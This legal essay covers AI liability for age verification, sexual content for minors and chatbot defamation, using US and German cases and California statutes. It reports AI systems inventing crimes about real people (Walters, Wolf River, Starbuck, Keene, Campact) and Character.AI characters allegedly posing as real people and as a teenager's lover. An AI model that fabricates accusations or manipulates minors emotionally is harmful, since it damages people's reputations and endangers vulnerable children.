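A chatbot may lawfully write sexually explicit text for an adult, but sending the same text to a child may be illegal. The external fact here is the reader's age, not the age of a person in a picture. This should be easier for a company to deal with, because the reader is its customer and it can ask. But a child who wants the material has a reason to lie, and a company that requires proof of age has to require it from adults too.

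### A magazine sold to a boy of 16

In October 1965, Sam Ginsberg sold two "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy on each of two days at his stationery shop on Long Island. The magazines were not obscene for adults, and he could legally sell them to anyone aged 17 or over. But New York made it a crime to "knowingly" sell younger people pictures of nudity that were "harmful to minors". A judge convicted him and suspended the sentence.

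In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a New York law against selling sexual material to minors. Justice Brennan, who had written the Court's opinion in *Smith v. California* nine years earlier, also wrote this one. He doubted that the legislature's claim about harm to young people was an accepted scientific fact, but he thought it was enough that the claim was not irrational. Parents who disagreed could still buy the magazines for their children.

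The New York statute defined "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a seller who had reason to know the buyer's age, or grounds for a suspicion that called for further inquiry. This is constructive knowledge, which is close to negligence. But the statute excused an "honest mistake" if the seller had made "a reasonable bona fide attempt" to learn the buyer's true age. Ginsberg objected that it did not specify how much effort a seller had to make, and the Court called the objection "wholly without merit".

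New York's 1967 replacement statute gave a seller an affirmative defence if he had reasonable cause to believe the buyer was at least 17 and the buyer had shown him a draft card, driving licence, birth certificate or other "official or apparently official document". The word "apparently" meant that a convincing forgery protected the seller. Jadowski, the Wisconsin defendant who had seen a false identity card, had no such protection, and neither do film producers in most of the country.

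Brennan's opinions in Smith v. California and Ginsberg v. New York are easier to reconcile if one considers how a cautious seller would respond to each law. Booksellers like Smith would have stocked fewer books, leaving every reader in Los Angeles with fewer to choose from. A seller like Ginsberg would ask young-looking customers for identification, and adults could still buy the magazines. Because he could see who looked young, he would not need to ask a 50-year-old for proof of age. A website cannot see its visitors, so it has to ask all of them or none.

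### Age checks for pornography sites

A 2023 Texas law requires some commercial websites to verify that all their visitors are adults, for example from a government identity document. Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld* explains that the law covers a site when more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Free Speech Coalition, the trade association that had won the 2002 case on computer-generated images, sued.

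The trial judge ruled for the association, partly because he thought there were "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. An appeals court reversed him on the age checks, and in June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld them 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

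The justices divided mainly over which test to apply. Under *strict scrutiny*, a law that restricts speech because of its content fails if a less restrictive law would work as well. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the law survives if it serves an important purpose and does not burden much more speech than necessary. In 2004 the Court held that the federal law with the credit-card defence was probably unconstitutional because it burdened adults too heavily. In *Paxton* it recognised a burden on adults but applied intermediate scrutiny (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, 2025).

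Justice Thomas, for the majority, reasoned that a state that may keep this material from children may also use ordinary means of enforcing an age limit, including proof of age, and that the law therefore burdened adults' speech "only incidentally". Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought that a law that makes adults identify themselves before reading lawful material restricts that material directly. She would have required Texas to show that it could not protect children equally well while burdening adults less.

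Kagan seems right that checking age online burdens adults more than checking it at a shop counter. A shop assistant glances at a licence and hands it back, but a website receives a copy or pays another company to receive one. The Texas law forbids keeping the identifying information, but visitors have to trust that the site obeys.

The Texas law has an advantage over strict liability because it punishes a site for failing to check ages. A site that runs a proper check commits no violation when a boy gets through with his father's licence.

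*Paxton* is of limited use for chatbots. Sexual material makes up much less than a third of what a general chatbot produces, so a law with Texas's one-third threshold would not cover the chatbot. A law that required proof of age to use a chatbot at all would also cover people asking about tax or homework. Thomas's argument depended on the state's power to keep sexual material from minors, so it would not easily justify that broader requirement.

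### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app on which users hold long conversations with invented characters. Sewell Setzer began using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the characters presented themselves as real people, one of them as his lover, and that his mental health declined severely after he started using the app. The Tech Policy Press case tracker lists claims for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and allegations that the company failed to take reasonable care of minors and deliberately targeted them.

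Character Technologies accepted users from the age of 13, so it could not claim to be unaware that children were using the app. This put it in a worse position than an adults-only service that a child had deceived about their age. The dispute was over what it owed the children it had chosen to admit.

The company asked the court to dismiss the suit. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed but dismissed those against Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.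 She reasoned that the conversations may have done the harm, but that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

A missing age check falls on the design side of that line because it exists before anyone uses the chatbot and is the same for every user. If a court accepts it as a defect, the company cannot defend itself by saying it did not know a user's age, because the defect caused that ignorance. The South Carolina woman suing xAI makes a similar argument about consent.

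A missing age check is hard to separate from the content of the conversations, though. The check matters only because some of them are unsuitable for children. A claimant who shows that the check was missing must still show that its absence caused harm, and to do that she has to point to what the characters said, which the defendants would call expression. Judge Conway was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, written from the family's side, emphasizes this, but Conway left the question open for later.

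The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The trial judge's ruling on the motion to dismiss does not bind other courts. By the time of the settlement, Character Technologies had stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18.

### Laws that create knowledge

California's first attempt to define what a chatbot company must know, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). It covers *companion chatbots*, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition probably includes most general chatbots. If the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take "reasonable measures" against sexual content.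 An injured person can recover at least $1,000 for each violation.

The part on sexual content covers only explicit "visual material" and statements that directly tell the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An explicit story with no picture and no instruction to the reader seems to fall outside it.

The Act does not define "knows." The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that its meaning may depend on what information the operator collects. If so, an operator that never asks about age owes the extra duties to fewer children than one that does.

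The Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which California passed at the same time and which applies from January 2027, makes it harder for a developer to claim that it did not know a user's age. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system must ask for the user's age. Apps must request the user's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult) from the operating system when the user downloads and launches them. A developer that receives this signal is legally deemed to have "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026). The developer is also treated as knowing the age range when the user moves from the app to the website.

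This rule settles the problem of a company whose software holds a fact that no employee has read. A court only has to determine whether the signal arrived, which the company's records will show, and not what anyone at the company knew. Notices under the Take It Down Act work in much the same way. The developer must request the signal, so it cannot stay ignorant by choosing not to ask.

The age signal under AB 1043 is only what somebody typed when setting up the device. A 15-year-old boy setting up his own phone has much more reason to lie than a mother setting up her daughter's. If he does, every app receives a signal that he is an adult, and AB 1043 gives the developer grounds for treating him as one. According to *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), a briefing by the law firm ZwillGen, a developer with "internal clear and convincing information" that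 the signal is wrong must rely on that information instead. One remark about a maths teacher would probably not meet that standard, but months of conversations about ninth-grade homework might.

There is also no signal for someone who only ever uses the chatbot in a web browser.

### From knowledge to a duty to find out

In September 2026 California replaced the weaker part of its first chatbot law, the duties that applied only if an operator knew a user was a minor. Under Senate Bill 1119, an operator must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. The bill is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

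For apps, the operator can rely on the AB 1043 signal. Without that signal, the operator must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor", a standard borrowed from California's social media law. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the regulations that the state's Attorney General has proposed to explain this standard. They would accept facial analysis, identity documents and some cryptographic proofs, but not a user's own statement of age. An age typed into a phone at setup would therefore count as knowledge, but the same age typed into a website would not. This difference makes sense if a parent entered the age on the phone, but it is hard to defend if the child did.

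An operator that admits children must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child" or engaging in "obscene matter" with them, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use the chatbot for at most one hour per session and two hours per day. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue.

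The drafting has two apparent weaknesses. California's criminal law uses "obscene matter" for material that is unlawful even for adults, and "harmful matter" for material that is unsuitable only for minors. The magazines in Ginsberg would not have been obscene matter. The ban on romantic interest will cover much sexual role-play, but a chatbot that simply writes an explicit story for a child may violate neither rule. There also seems to be a six-month gap in protection, because the old duties towards known minors end on 1 January 2027 and most of their replacements start on 1 July.

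California considered two stricter rules but adopted neither. In 2025 the legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as sexual conversation. Because almost any language model is capable of such conduct, Governor Newsom feared the bill would amount to a ban on minors using the products, and he vetoed it. Another bill, SB 300, would have required operators to "prevent" sexual content for known minors instead of taking reasonable measures against it. Industry groups objected that this changed the legal standard before anyone had seen how the existing one worked. SB 300 passed the state Senate 38–0, but Adam's Law repealed the provision it would have amended and kept the "reasonable measures" standard.

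An operator cannot defend itself by saying it did not know a user was a child, but it is not liable under this part of the law if its filter fails despite reasonable care. This seems sensible because an operator that is unsure of a user's age can safely provide the child's version, whereas no filter catches every prohibited sentence.

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further on both points. As introduced, it would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age by a method more reliable than a typed birth date and to bar minors from AI companions. It would also make it a crime, with fines of up to $100,000, to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it poses a risk of soliciting minors to engage in sexual conduct.

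The mental element in that offence concerns the product's risk, not a user's age, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company knew a particular user was 15. General knowledge, which courts have been reluctant to accept without a statute, would be enough. The verification duty is the part most open to challenge under *Paxton*, because adults would have to prove their age before asking a chatbot about anything.

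### How software estimates age

All these laws depend on how well a company can tell a child from an adult without relying on what the user types. Checking an identity document is the most accurate method, but many people don't want to hand one over. The two main alternatives are to look at the user's face or behaviour.

For facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie. The software finds the face, converts it to numbers and passes these to a neural network trained on many photographs of people of known age. The network returns an estimate, such as 21.4 years. A separate test checks that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera.

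Accuracy is usually measured by the *mean absolute error*, the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six age-estimation systems in 2024. On a set of visa photographs, the best had an average error of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 for the best system in 2014. Errors were nearly always larger for women's faces than for men's. Products have probably improved since, and Yoti, a British company that sells age estimation, reports an average error of little more than a year for teenagers.

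Age-estimation software with an average error of three years can separate a child of 8 from an adult of 30, but the error is a serious problem at 18. Suppose a chatbot company uses software with an average error of 3.1 years, and the errors follow a bell curve and are as often too high as too low. The standard deviation is then about 3.9 years. If the company treats anyone with an estimate of 18 or more as an adult, 45 per cent of users aged 17½ will pass. To stop 95 per cent of them, it must raise the cut-off to 1.645 standard deviations above 17½, or about 23.9. The table gives the share of users at each age whom the software would treat as adults.

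| True age | Cut-off at 18 | Cut-off at 23.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 15½ | 26% | 1.5% |
| 17½ | 45% | 5% |
| 20 | 70% | 16% |
| 25 | 96% | 61% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 94% |

If the company has a million adult users, spread evenly between 18 and 67, it wrongly refuses about 31,000 of them with the cut-off at 18. With the cut-off at 23.9, it refuses about 120,000, or 12 per cent. Almost 100,000 of these are between 18 and 24, about seven in ten adults in that age group. Chatbot users are younger than the population as a whole, so the real share of adult users refused would be higher.

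With better software that has an average error of 1.3 years for all ages, the cut-off needed to stop 95 per cent of 17½-year-olds falls to about 20.2, and the company refuses only about 45,000 adults. But real errors don't follow a neat bell curve. If a system tends to overestimate teenagers' ages, more of them will pass than the table shows.

How much a refused adult loses depends on what happens next. British shops that sell alcohol ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, and a company can do the same by using the estimate only to decide who must show a document. In the example, 120,000 of the 1,000,000 adults would then have to prove their age. Under Adam's Law, an adult whom the company mistakes for a child loses much less than they would if excluded, because they can still use the chatbot, with shorter sessions and no romance.

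The liability rule affects where companies set the cut-off. If a company owes damages for every minor who gets through but nothing for a refused adult, it will raise the cut-off as long as the damages it avoids exceed the revenue it loses. A standard of reasonable care lets a court or regulator also consider the adults who are refused. The standard can also specify an acceptable error rate in advance, so that companies know it before a case reaches a jury.

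Companies can estimate a user's age from behaviour, without a camera. They train software on accounts whose owners' ages they believe they know, to find patterns that separate minors from adults, such as topics, phrasing, hours of activity and account age. OpenAI began using such a system for ChatGPT in January 2026, and adults it misclassifies can verify their age with a selfie or identity check. These systems can misjudge age because new users have no history, a father who helps with homework may look like a pupil, and some ages in the training data are false. Companies seldom publish their error rates, so outsiders cannot produce a table like the one above.

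A behavioural score again raises the question of what the company knows. Suppose a user's phone sends an adult signal, but the company's software rates the user 60 per cent likely to be a minor. AB 1043 requires the company to follow the signal unless it has clear and convincing information to the contrary, and 60 per cent is well short of that. A company can therefore judge that a user is more likely than not a child and still treat them as an adult. A lower threshold would protect more children, but it would also increase the legal risk for any company that calculated a score.

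### The privacy objections

Every age check makes the company collect information it did not have before. An identity document links a person's name to sexual reading or to a private conversation. Criminals also try to steal these documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers who breached an outside contractor may have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to contest a decision about their age.

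EPIC's *Supreme Court Rules that Government Can Impose Age Verification Requirements* (2025) accepts that legislatures may require special protection for children online. EPIC, a privacy organisation, had asked the Court to allow this only where the law respects users' speech and privacy rights. It complains that *Paxton* gives legislatures too little reason to choose methods that protect privacy. The criticism is strongest as an objection to the method of verification rather than the age limit, because courts applying *Paxton* may well uphold a law even if it is careless about privacy.

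Estimating age from behaviour doesn't require identity documents, but it does require the company to analyse what people write. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Software that guesses a user's age from months of conversation uses the same material. A rule meant to protect children may therefore give a company a reason to study them more closely, unless the rule also forbids using the analysis for anything else.

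Age checks also deter some speech. An adult who wants to ask about an affair, an abortion or an abusive husband may decide not to ask a service that holds a copy of their passport. The effect is hard to measure, but it is much smaller if the check applies only to sexual content and anonymous users can still use the rest of the chatbot, which is a good reason to prefer this design to the one in the GUARD Act.

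The AB 1043 signal reveals the least about a user, since an app receives only an age bracket, but it is also the easiest to falsify. Cryptographic proofs are meant to avoid this trade-off. An office that has already checked a person's age, such as a bank or a licensing authority, issues a digital credential, and the person's phone can then prove to a website that the credential's holder is over 18 without revealing anything else. The proposed California regulations would accept such proofs. The proofs don't help an adult who has no identity document, and a minor can still borrow an older brother's phone.

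## Chatbots and false statements about people

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and it is called libel when written. The external fact here is whether the statement is true. A sentence accusing a man of embezzlement reads the same whether or not he took the money, and a chatbot writes it by predicting likely words, not by looking up what he did. Truth is often harder to check than age because no document records that a person has never committed a crime.

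### How American libel law came to require fault

Libel was originally a strict liability wrong. Under the common law, the judge-made law that America inherited from England, a claimant had to show only that the defendant had published something damaging about them. Courts presumed the statement was false, and the publisher could avoid liability by proving it true. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic sketch about an invented churchwarden called Artemus Jones. A real barrister of that name sued, and the House of Lords upheld his award of £1,750 in damages even though the writer had not meant him. English law still makes the defendant prove truth, but Parliament has added defences, including one for people who reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest.

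The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned strict liability for criticism of public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Supporters of Martin Luther King had bought a full-page advertisement in the *Times* about the treatment of civil rights protesters in Montgomery, Alabama. It contained mistakes, such as saying that the police had arrested King seven times instead of four. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued although the advertisement did not name him, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

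In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, Justice Brennan returned to his reasoning about the chilling effect in *Smith v. California*. A critic who must guarantee every fact will keep quiet even about things that are true, because he may be unable to prove them or to afford the trial. The Court therefore required public officials to prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any spite. The Court extended the rule to other public figures in 1967, and a year later it explained that a publisher is reckless if he actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth.

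The Supreme Court left private people more protection in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). A magazine of the far-right John Birch Society had falsely called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had killed, a "Leninist". Justice Powell reasoned that public figures can usually get the press to carry their answer to a lie and that most of them chose public life and its risks, neither of which was true of Gertz. States may therefore let a private person win without proving actual malice, but they may not impose liability without fault, and most have settled on negligence. A claimant who proves only negligence can recover for actual harm. To get punitive damages, or presumed damages that need no proof of loss, the claimant must prove actual malice, at least when the statement concerns a public matter.

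Powell's argument that public figures can answer false statements is weaker for chatbots. A senator can reply to a newspaper article in the next day's paper, but a chatbot may repeat an accusation in thousands of private conversations that the senator never sees. Fame is little help in answering those accusations, which weakens the case for giving public figures less protection.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

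In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary contained a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation, according to ABA Journal. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, knew that his version of ChatGPT had no data as recent as the lawsuit, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl never published the accusation, but Walters sued OpenAI for defaming him to Riehl.

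In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of a county court in Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three independent reasons (Tedone 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact without checking it. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and he knew from experience that it could produce "flat-out fictional responses".

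The second reason was that Walters could not prove fault. To show negligence, he needed evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short, and he had none. He argued instead that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would invent things. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took, which would amount to strict liability. She also treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce errors and warn users were "industry-leading", and Walters offered no evidence to contradict this.

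Finally, Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted under questioning that he had suffered no harm, and he had never asked for a retraction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages.

Cason seems right that knowing that errors will happen is not negligence, since every newspaper knows it will sometimes print a falsehood. But an editor usually reads a story before a newspaper accuses someone of a crime, and nobody read ChatGPT's sentence before Riehl did. A better-prepared claimant could have asked what checks were practical for accusations against named people, which is a narrower question than whether to release the product at all. Goldman points out that relying on industry practice has another weakness, because OpenAI is large enough to set the standard by which courts then judge it.

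### What a warning does

In *Walters*, the warnings affected what the output meant to Riehl and counted as part of the care OpenAI had taken. According to an analysis from AEI, a Washington think tank, the ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. Goldman notes that if the warnings alone are enough to defeat a claim, no plaintiff can win a case of this kind.

A general warning that the output may be wrong is a weak form of care because it doesn't help readers tell true statements from false ones. Suppose the state has sued one solar contractor in 100, and an AI summary reports every real lawsuit but also falsely reports a lawsuit against one in 200 of the other contractors. Among 20,000 contractors, the summary would report 200 real lawsuits and 99 false ones. Even a customer who knew these error rates should think a reported lawsuit about 67 per cent likely to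 be real, and few people would sign a contract at those odds. The contractor also bears the loss, although the warning goes to the customer.

Similarly, under older libel law, a newspaper that prints a rumour can still be liable for it even if it adds that the rumour may be untrue. Riehl was an unusual reader because he had inside knowledge and checked the answer at once, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases where readers know nothing about the subject and have no reason to doubt the answer.

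### Claimants with better evidence

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, noticed late in 2024 that customers were cancelling. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The state had never sued the company. Wolf River alleges that none of the pages Google cited reported such a lawsuit, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. The company sued Google in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court that summer. The case does not seem to have produced a ruling on liability.

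Wolf River's case is close to the opposite of *Walters*. The company can show a jury cancelled contracts, and its customers apparently believed what they read. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, negligence will be enough, and the company can name a precaution that Google allegedly missed, comparing the summary with the pages it cites. Whether Wolf River has ever been sued is an external fact, but Google's system had the cited pages when it wrote the summary, so whether they mention a lawsuit is not.

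Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, must meet a harder standard but has a longer record of complaints. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee wrote to him about it, then told him two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received notices from his lawyers on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October, including that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true.

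In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss the suit. Both sides accepted for the moment that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. At this stage, Delaware law required only that his account be possible. Adams considered it possible that the notices identified these statements and reached the people responsible for policing the output, and that those people did nothing. Adams distinguished *Walters* because the judge in that case had ruled after the exchange of evidence, whereas nobody had yet shown what warnings Google's users saw. Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, describe Delaware's rules on this point as unusually permissive, so the decision is weak evidence of who will win.

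Part of Starbuck's evidence is output from Google's AI, which allegedly stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before the exchange of evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) singles it out. The chatbot's statements are very weak evidence, because a chatbot normally has no access to records of its other conversations or to its makers' motives, and it produced these statements in the same way as the accusations that Starbuck says are invented.

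James Keene has brought a similar suit against Google in Illinois. The television series "Black Bird" tells how Keene, then a prisoner, befriended a suspected serial killer for the FBI. In May 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, allegedly included a statement that Keene was serving life for murdering three women, so the system seems to have combined information about the two men. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the complaint he refiled in October alleges that similar statements kept appearing until late September, long after he had told Google they were wrong.

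### Germany: an order that requires no fault

German courts have moved faster, partly because they can order a company to stop without finding it at fault. In August 2025 Grok's account on X told a user that Campact, a German campaign group, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any. The Regional Court of Hamburg (2025) issued an interim order against xAI the next month, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on its own account. It also thought users would be especially likely to take Grok's posts as fact, because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. No later decision seems to have changed the order.

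The Munich judgment against Google is more detailed. In January 2026, people who searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", as Google's autocomplete suggested, saw an AI Overview that began "Yes" and connected the publisher to dubious firms. None of the linked pages made that connection. The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used, so they submitted its online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

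The Regional Court of Munich I (2026) treated the overview as Google's own statement and granted an injunction in May. Google argued that readers could check the links. The judges replied that a publisher remains responsible for a statement even if further research would disprove it, and that a summary nobody could rely on would have little value. They considered free speech but gave it less weight here because an algorithm's output does not express anybody's conviction.

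Most of the claims damaged the publisher's reputation, so Google had to prove them true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The court did not think it damaging to say that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, so the publisher had to prove that claim false. The publisher lost on that claim because it had offered no evidence. American claimants usually have to prove falsity on matters of public concern, so the same evidence could produce opposite results in the two countries.

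Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google said in June it would appeal. Other German judges may not follow the Munich ruling. Days later, a Berlin court decided that users understand these overviews as summaries of other people's websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial communication. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds the Berlin view closer to how AI search works. But the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and its reasoning does not fit an accusation that appears on none of the websites.

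An injunction against a company that was not at fault is easier to defend than an award of damages, because it tells the company what to do next and does not punish it for what it could not have known. A German court can fine the company for breaching the injunction only if the company was to blame for the breach.

### Volokh's proposal

Eugene Volokh's article *Large Libel Models?* (2023) proposes a notice rule for American defamation law. A company would not be liable for a chatbot's first false statement about a public figure, because nobody at the company knew of it. If someone then told the company about that specific statement and the chatbot kept producing it, the company could be liable for the repetitions, because it would know the statement was false or seriously doubt its truth, as *New York Times v. Sullivan* requires. Private figures could also sue for negligent design if they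 had suffered actual harm.

The proposal fits the constitutional rule well, and the public loses little because the company can keep offering the chatbot and need only deal with statements that someone has challenged. But it assumes that the company can stop the chatbot from repeating a particular falsehood and can tell whether the complaint is right.

Stopping a chatbot from repeating a false accusation is hard. The model does not store the false sentence anywhere and can word the accusation in countless ways, so blocking the exact sentence achieves little. Blocking the person's name works, but it also blocks true statements about that person and everyone else with the same name. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response instead of writing certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT had described him as a criminal in a bribery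 scandal that he had helped to expose.

Better methods lie between these. The company can add a correction to the model's instructions whenever the person's name comes up, or have a second model compare each answer with a list of statements that the company has agreed to block. Both methods can miss some repetitions. If 10,000 people a year ask about someone and one answer in ten contains a false accusation, a filter that catches 99 per cent of those answers still lets ten through. Holding the company liable for every repetition would be strict liability after notice. It seems fairer to ask whether the company took reasonable steps once it knew. A handful of repetitions after a serious attempt to prevent them would not show actual malice.

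Neither case has yet produced evidence of what Google did, so the repetitions that Keene and Starbuck allege do not show that it tried to prevent them and failed. In the Munich case, the overview changed, and a later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. The court still granted the injunction because, even by Google's own account, nobody could rule out that the old statements would return.

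Starbuck's list also exposes a gap in the proposal. The alleged accusations kept changing, from sexual assault to a restraining order to a shooting. If a notice covers only the statement it quotes, he would have to discover and report each new accusation after strangers had already read it. If it covers everything about him, the company must guarantee every sentence about him. A middle course would treat repeated complaints as notice that the company's system invents crimes about this person. The company could then block any accusation against him that does not come from a source it can identify.

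A complaint does not prove that a statement is false. Lance Armstrong sued the *Sunday Times* over reports that he had doped, and the newspaper paid him to settle in 2006. Years later he admitted doping and had to repay the money. A chatbot company that deleted every accusation its subject denied would have protected him too. A rule that punished companies only for leaving statements up, as the removal duty in the Take It Down Act does, would favour people with something to hide. American courts have long held that a denial alone does not prove that a reporter who published anyway had serious doubts, since guilty people also deny accusations.

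A reporter normally has a source to set against the denial of the person accused. When a chatbot has none, or cites an article that does not exist, the denial is the only evidence. A company that receives a complaint can look for a source without deciding whether the accusation is true. If a reputable newspaper reported it, the company can leave the statement up and attribute it. If nothing supports the accusation, the company should stop the chatbot from repeating it, and loses little by doing so even if the accusation later turns out to be right. The Munich judges expected Google to do much the same after the complaint, by comparing the overview with the pages behind it.

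### Whose state of mind?

In *Sullivan*, the *New York Times* had articles in its own files that contradicted parts of the advertisement, but nobody noticed. Brennan held that having the articles did not prove actual malice, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the necessary state of mind. Adams applied the same requirement to Google, which is difficult because nobody at Google decided to publish the sentence about the shooting.

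Courts would have difficulty attributing the required state of mind to the model itself. A model might in some sense contain the information that Starbuck has no criminal record, but courts have no settled way to decide whether software doubts its output, and legal theories for agents without intentions mostly focus on the company instead. The engineers who build a system usually have no beliefs about the particular people it describes, such as Starbuck. Walters lost on this point because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

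The people who handle complaints can know about a particular statement. If they have the authority to block it and don't, they resemble an editor who lets a story run after someone has pointed out the error. Google argued that notices to its legal department did not show what the responsible staff knew. Adams thought the legal department might be among those responsible, since running such a system is a team effort. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by keeping its lawyers away from its engineers.

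A legislature could treat a valid notice as knowledge, as California does with age signals. For private claimants, that would probably be constitutional, because ignoring a clear warning is at least negligent. For public figures, it might not be, because *Sullivan* requires actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or doubted its truth, and an unread notice creates neither knowledge nor doubt. However, the Supreme Court has held that deliberately avoiding the truth can show actual malice, so a company that sends complaints to an address nobody reads risks such a finding.

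## Strict liability, negligence and knowledge compared

In *Smith v. California*, Justice Brennan judged a liability rule by how a cautious bookseller would respond to it. Economists who study accident law also judge rules by how people would respond, using numbers. An invented example shows how strict liability, negligence and a knowledge standard would change what a deployer does.

### A million requests

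Suppose a deployer's image service receives a million requests a year, and 1,000 of them ask for a sexual picture of a minor or of an adult who has not consented. The system cannot tell which requests these are. Each picture would do $50,000 of harm to the person shown.

The deployer can buy two precautions. Filter A refuses requests that look suspicious. It costs $1 million a year, including the value of the lawful requests it refuses by mistake, and it stops 90 per cent of the harmful pictures. Check B requires the person in each photograph to prove her age and give consent. Adding it to the filter costs another $8 million and raises the share stopped to 99 per cent.

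| Precautions | Cost | Harmful pictures made | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1,000 | $50m | $50m |
| Filter A | $1m | 100 | $5m | $6m |
| Filter A and check B | $9m | 10 | $0.5m | $9.5m |

Economists usually define negligence by Judge Learned Hand's formula from a 1947 case, as Harvard's *Legal Theory* explains. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent. Filter A costs $1 million and prevents $45 million of harm, so leaving it out is negligent. Check B would cost $8 million and prevent another $4.5 million of harm, so a careful deployer can leave it out.

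Under strict liability the deployer pays for every harmful picture, so it chooses the option with the lowest total in the last column. That is filter A alone, which it also chooses under negligence. Both rules therefore result in 100 harmful pictures, but under strict liability the deployer bears the remaining $5 million, which falls on the 100 people shown under negligence.

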